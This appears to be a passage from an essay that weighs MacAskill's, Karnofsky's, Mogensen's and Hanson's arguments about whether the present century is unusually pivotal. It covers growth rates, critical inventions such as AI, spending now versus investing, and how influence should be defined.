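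MacAskill argues that the long-run future may depend on how people handle particular inventions, such as artificial intelligence or especially dangerous weapons. When progress is faster, people make more of the possible inventions each century, so they are more likely to reach a critical one. Suppose that one critical invention lies in the next twenty doublings of output, with an equal chance of falling in each. A century of 2% annual growth contains nearly three doublings, which gives a 14% chance of reaching it. At the pre-industrial average of 0.05%, the chance is less than 0.4%.

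Fast growth is a good reason to think the stakes are high, at least if inventions keep pace with output. It is a weaker reason to think that people living through it have unusual power, because slower growth would delay the critical invention without preventing it. Twenty doublings of output would take about 28,000 years at the slow rate instead of 700, but the people alive at the end would face the same choice.

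The argument also assumes that fast growth happens only once. If civilisation collapsed and recovered many times, there would be many periods of fast growth, and the 10% would have to be divided among them. MacAskill thinks humanity would very probably recover even from the destruction of advanced civilisation, so this possibility deserves some weight.

### What is left for this century

As MacAskill acknowledges, someone deciding whether to act now needs to know about this century, not about the next ten thousand years. If all 100 centuries are equally likely to contain the most influential time, each gets 0.1%. The figure is higher if fast growth ends sooner:

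| How much longer fast growth lasts | Chance for each century |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 1% |
| 400 years | 2.5% |
| 200 years | 5% |

Nobody knows how long fast growth will last, so a fair estimate has to combine several of these rows. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it lasts only two more centuries and a 98% chance that it lasts another 10,000 years. This century's chance of being pivotal is then about 0.2%, and half of that comes from the unlikely short period. Raising the probability of the short period to 10% raises the figure to 0.6%, and raising it to 50% gives 2.6%. The case for this century in particular therefore depends mostly on how likely a transition is soon, and the best evidence about that comes from automation, not the present growth rate.

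The table also keeps the 10% fixed however long fast growth lasts, which is doubtful. At 2% growth, the economy would double 286 times in ten thousand years but fewer than six times in two centuries. If growth fades after two centuries, people will make far fewer inventions while it is fast, so 5% is probably too high. If growth ends in an explosion, they might make most of the important inventions within a few decades, and 5% could be too low. If fast growth ends soon, that makes this century more important only if something decisive happens before or at that end.

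In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky also arrives at about 0.1% per century, but starts from a supposed 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries. Karnofsky nevertheless gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, and admits that the roughly hundredfold gap between the two figures still requires evidence.

Karnofsky's estimate of the chance that the present is pivotal uses forecasts about AI, not the growth rate. He gives a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress will arrive by 2100. If it does, he puts the chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events at 50% or more. If that happens too, he gives at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the first two numbers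 gives a minimum of about 33%, and multiplying all three gives a minimum of about 17%.

MacAskill is much more doubtful, mainly because he starts from a very low prior probability that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. He thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but probably not today. Still, his original forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, suggests that even a 0.1% probability might justify spending significant resources on whatever would be best if the claim were true. The probability matters more for deciding how much to spend now and how much to save.

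### Whether fast change makes people more powerful

MacAskill's other reservation is that rapid change makes long-term plans less reliable. A donor in a stable world can fund something that will be useful in three hundred years, with little competition, because most people care mainly about their own lifetimes. When the world is changing fast, new technology can make such a plan pointless. For example, a fund set up in 1890 to maintain a city's horse troughs for two centuries would have lost its purpose within about forty years.

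This matters most for plans that must last a long time. A diplomat who helps write the rules for a new weapon needs to foresee only the next few years. Fast progress creates more opportunities of this kind but leaves less time to prepare for each one. MacAskill doesn't estimate which effect is larger, so even the direction of the link between growth and power is uncertain.

Earlier changes of growth regime give little reason to think that people living through one can steer it. Nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states, new diseases and steeper social hierarchies should follow. The people who built the first factories didn't choose the modern world either, and hardly any of them could have predicted what it would be like.

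Karnofsky answers in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* that people in earlier centuries affected the future chaotically and unpredictably, while people close to a transition can better foresee the effects of their actions. This is plausible if the transition is near and people recognise it, but it gives no reason to think a century is pivotal merely because it has fast growth.

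Another reason to expect later people to have more influence is that they will know more. MacAskill compares the present with 1600, when a well-educated European might have believed that witches could summon storms and would not have known about most threats to human survival. Such a person would have done better to pass money on to people today than to spend it on improving the distant future. The gap in knowledge between 1970 and today is smaller, but researchers developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s.

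Fast progress strengthens this argument for waiting, because the more quickly knowledge improves, the more people gain by leaving a decision to their successors. The argument doesn't apply when the critical invention arrives before the better knowledge does, because then the decision can't wait.

MacAskill calculates that if investments return one percentage point more than the growth rate of the world economy, a fund's share of that economy becomes seven times as large in 200 years. If the fund survives and does good in proportion to its share, spending the money now is better than saving it until the 2220s only if the present is more than seven times as influential. Fast growth alone is unlikely to justify believing that, because growth may also be fast in the 2220s.

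### What counts as influence

All these comparisons depend on what influence means. MacAskill measures it by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that this definition is unclear in ways that affect the conclusion.

The line between spending and investing is hard to draw. MacAskill counts it as investment when people use their time to persuade others to become impartial altruists, yet he seems to treat lasting changes in values made through religion as direct spending. If everything people do to prepare for later decisions counts as investment, those who live early in a period of fast growth have little influence by definition, however much they affect what follows. If investment includes every effort to improve the distant future,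 people who care mainly about that future can only invest, so they never have to decide when to spend.

MacAskill's treatment of knowledge causes another problem. He says that a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, without any way of knowing it, would not have been influential. But he also says that we should calculate expected good with our own probabilities, and by those the hunter-gatherer's opportunity might look enormous. Mogensen considers fixing this by imagining that past people tried to do the most good, working out what they would have chosen given their own beliefs, and then judging the result by ours. On this version, a century that produces a critical invention is influential only if people then would know what to do about it.

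Mogensen's most practical criticism is that MacAskill looks at the trend in influence when he should look at how the value of direct spending has changed relative to the value of investing. Suppose $1,000 does ten times as much good today as in 1600, whether it is spent directly or invested. If the two uses were equally good in 1600, they are equally good now, and the rise in influence is no reason to keep waiting. Likewise, fast growth favours acting now only if it raises the value of acting by more than it raises the value of saving.

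Mogensen also objects that MacAskill has changed Parfit's question. MacAskill asks whether people today are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live, which assumes that humanity survives. Parfit considered the present special because survival is in doubt. If a dangerous invention killed everyone in 2080, MacAskill's claim would be false, even though the people who could have prevented this would have had as much at stake as anyone in history. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which allows for early extinction.

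### Karnofsky's claim that every view is "wild"

In the roadmap to Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky argues that the present era is remarkable whatever happens to growth, because humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually and no other life appears to have done so.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky argues that life's expansion through the galaxy could begin soon after an explosion in productivity this century. A "conservative" might expect it to take 500 years, or even 100,000 years, with many civilisations rising and falling first. But on a chart of the galaxy's history 20 centimetres wide, 100,000 years would take up less than two thousandths of a millimetre, so even the conservative view places people alive today at the very start of the period in which life fills the galaxy.

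A "sceptic" thinks the expansion will never happen because it is impossible, nobody wants it, or humanity destroys itself first. Karnofsky gives these and similar possibilities a combined chance of more than 50%, but thinks being almost certain that one of them is true would itself be a "wild" position.

On the first two views, the era is extraordinary because of what it leads to, while on the sceptical view, "extraordinary" describes the sceptic's confidence. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the present need not be an especially important time, even if nobody could have been sure of that in advance. Karnofsky has a good argument against dismissing a galactic future, but it doesn't follow that every possible future makes the present special.

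Critics have also complained that the series lacks rigour. They say it gives no measure of importance for comparing centuries, and mixes the definition of "most important century" with the reasons for thinking that this century qualifies. Readers can therefore agree with the general idea while having quite different claims in mind. The critics add that calling a claim "wild" in advance is a way to deflect doubt, and that a title about one century doesn't fit well with an argument that treats the next thousand centuries alike.

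They similarly object that Karnofsky counts it among the signs that this century is special that growth can't continue for another 80 centuries or so, but doesn't explain why fast growth should make a decisive event more likely. MacAskill's point about inventions partly explains this, but it still leaves the chance of such an event this century at around 0.1% unless a transition is near.

Karnofsky uses the phrase "most important century" mainly as a "wake-up call", and would still consider the series right in essence if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. Some readers have replied that the series then doesn't need to rank this century above all later ones. A claim that AI will change the world enormously this century is easier to defend than a claim that nothing later will matter more, and it would justify much the same actions.

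Acceleration makes such rankings even less stable. Karnofsky imagines the first bacteria claiming to live in the most important five billion years, someone in the Scientific Revolution claiming the most important millennium, and a digital person in 2080 claiming the most important decade. Karnofsky says all of them could be right. But if each period is shorter and more eventful than the last, people in this century have no special reason to think their period is the final one.

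In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, growth has a more limited role. A galactic civilisation within 100,000 years would already be remarkable, and a return to accelerating growth could make it happen much sooner. The growth record matters to the argument because it shows the pace of change has risen greatly before, and so might again.

### Hanson's dream time

Hanson accepts that the present is a brief exception but draws a very different conclusion from it. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he points out that some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have many more children than their neighbours. He expects such groups to grow faster than the economy until most people again live near subsistence, unless a strong central authority prevents it.

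A group of 10,000 people that grew by 2% a year would outnumber today's world population in under 700 years. But it would have to keep its members and their preference for large families for more than twenty generations. A reader of the essay also doubted that those in charge would allow unlimited growth once it caused problems.

In Hanson's account, our distant descendants have more in common with foragers than with us. They live in scattered societies with slow growth and few new discoveries, though he thinks they will be basically happy. They remember the present as a "dreamtime", when people were rich enough to hold false beliefs and act on them without much harm to themselves. His examples include having few children and spending heavily on medicine that doesn't improve health.

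The present could be the richest and fastest-changing period in history and yet have little lasting effect, if competition eventually removes most of what is distinctive about it. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything Karnofsky says about growth and still deny that the present is pivotal.

Hanson doesn't go that far. The essay ends by suggesting that history may have depended on a few choices about matters such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, global warming or "rampaging robots", and that these choices might permanently change what is possible for later people. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years later, he says he had thought too little about how hard it might be to return to behaviour that helps societies survive. In September 2026 he still called the modern era "brief but consequential".

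MacAskill takes these choices seriously because almost everyone now belongs to one connected economy and can talk to almost everyone else, so people could in principle make a decision for the whole species. This reason has little to do with the growth rate, and the opportunity to make such a decision could last long after fast growth has ended. It will close once people's descendants have spread to other stars, because messages will take years to arrive and nobody will be able to coordinate them all. But MacAskill notes that people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and that light crosses the full width of the asteroid belt in about an hour.
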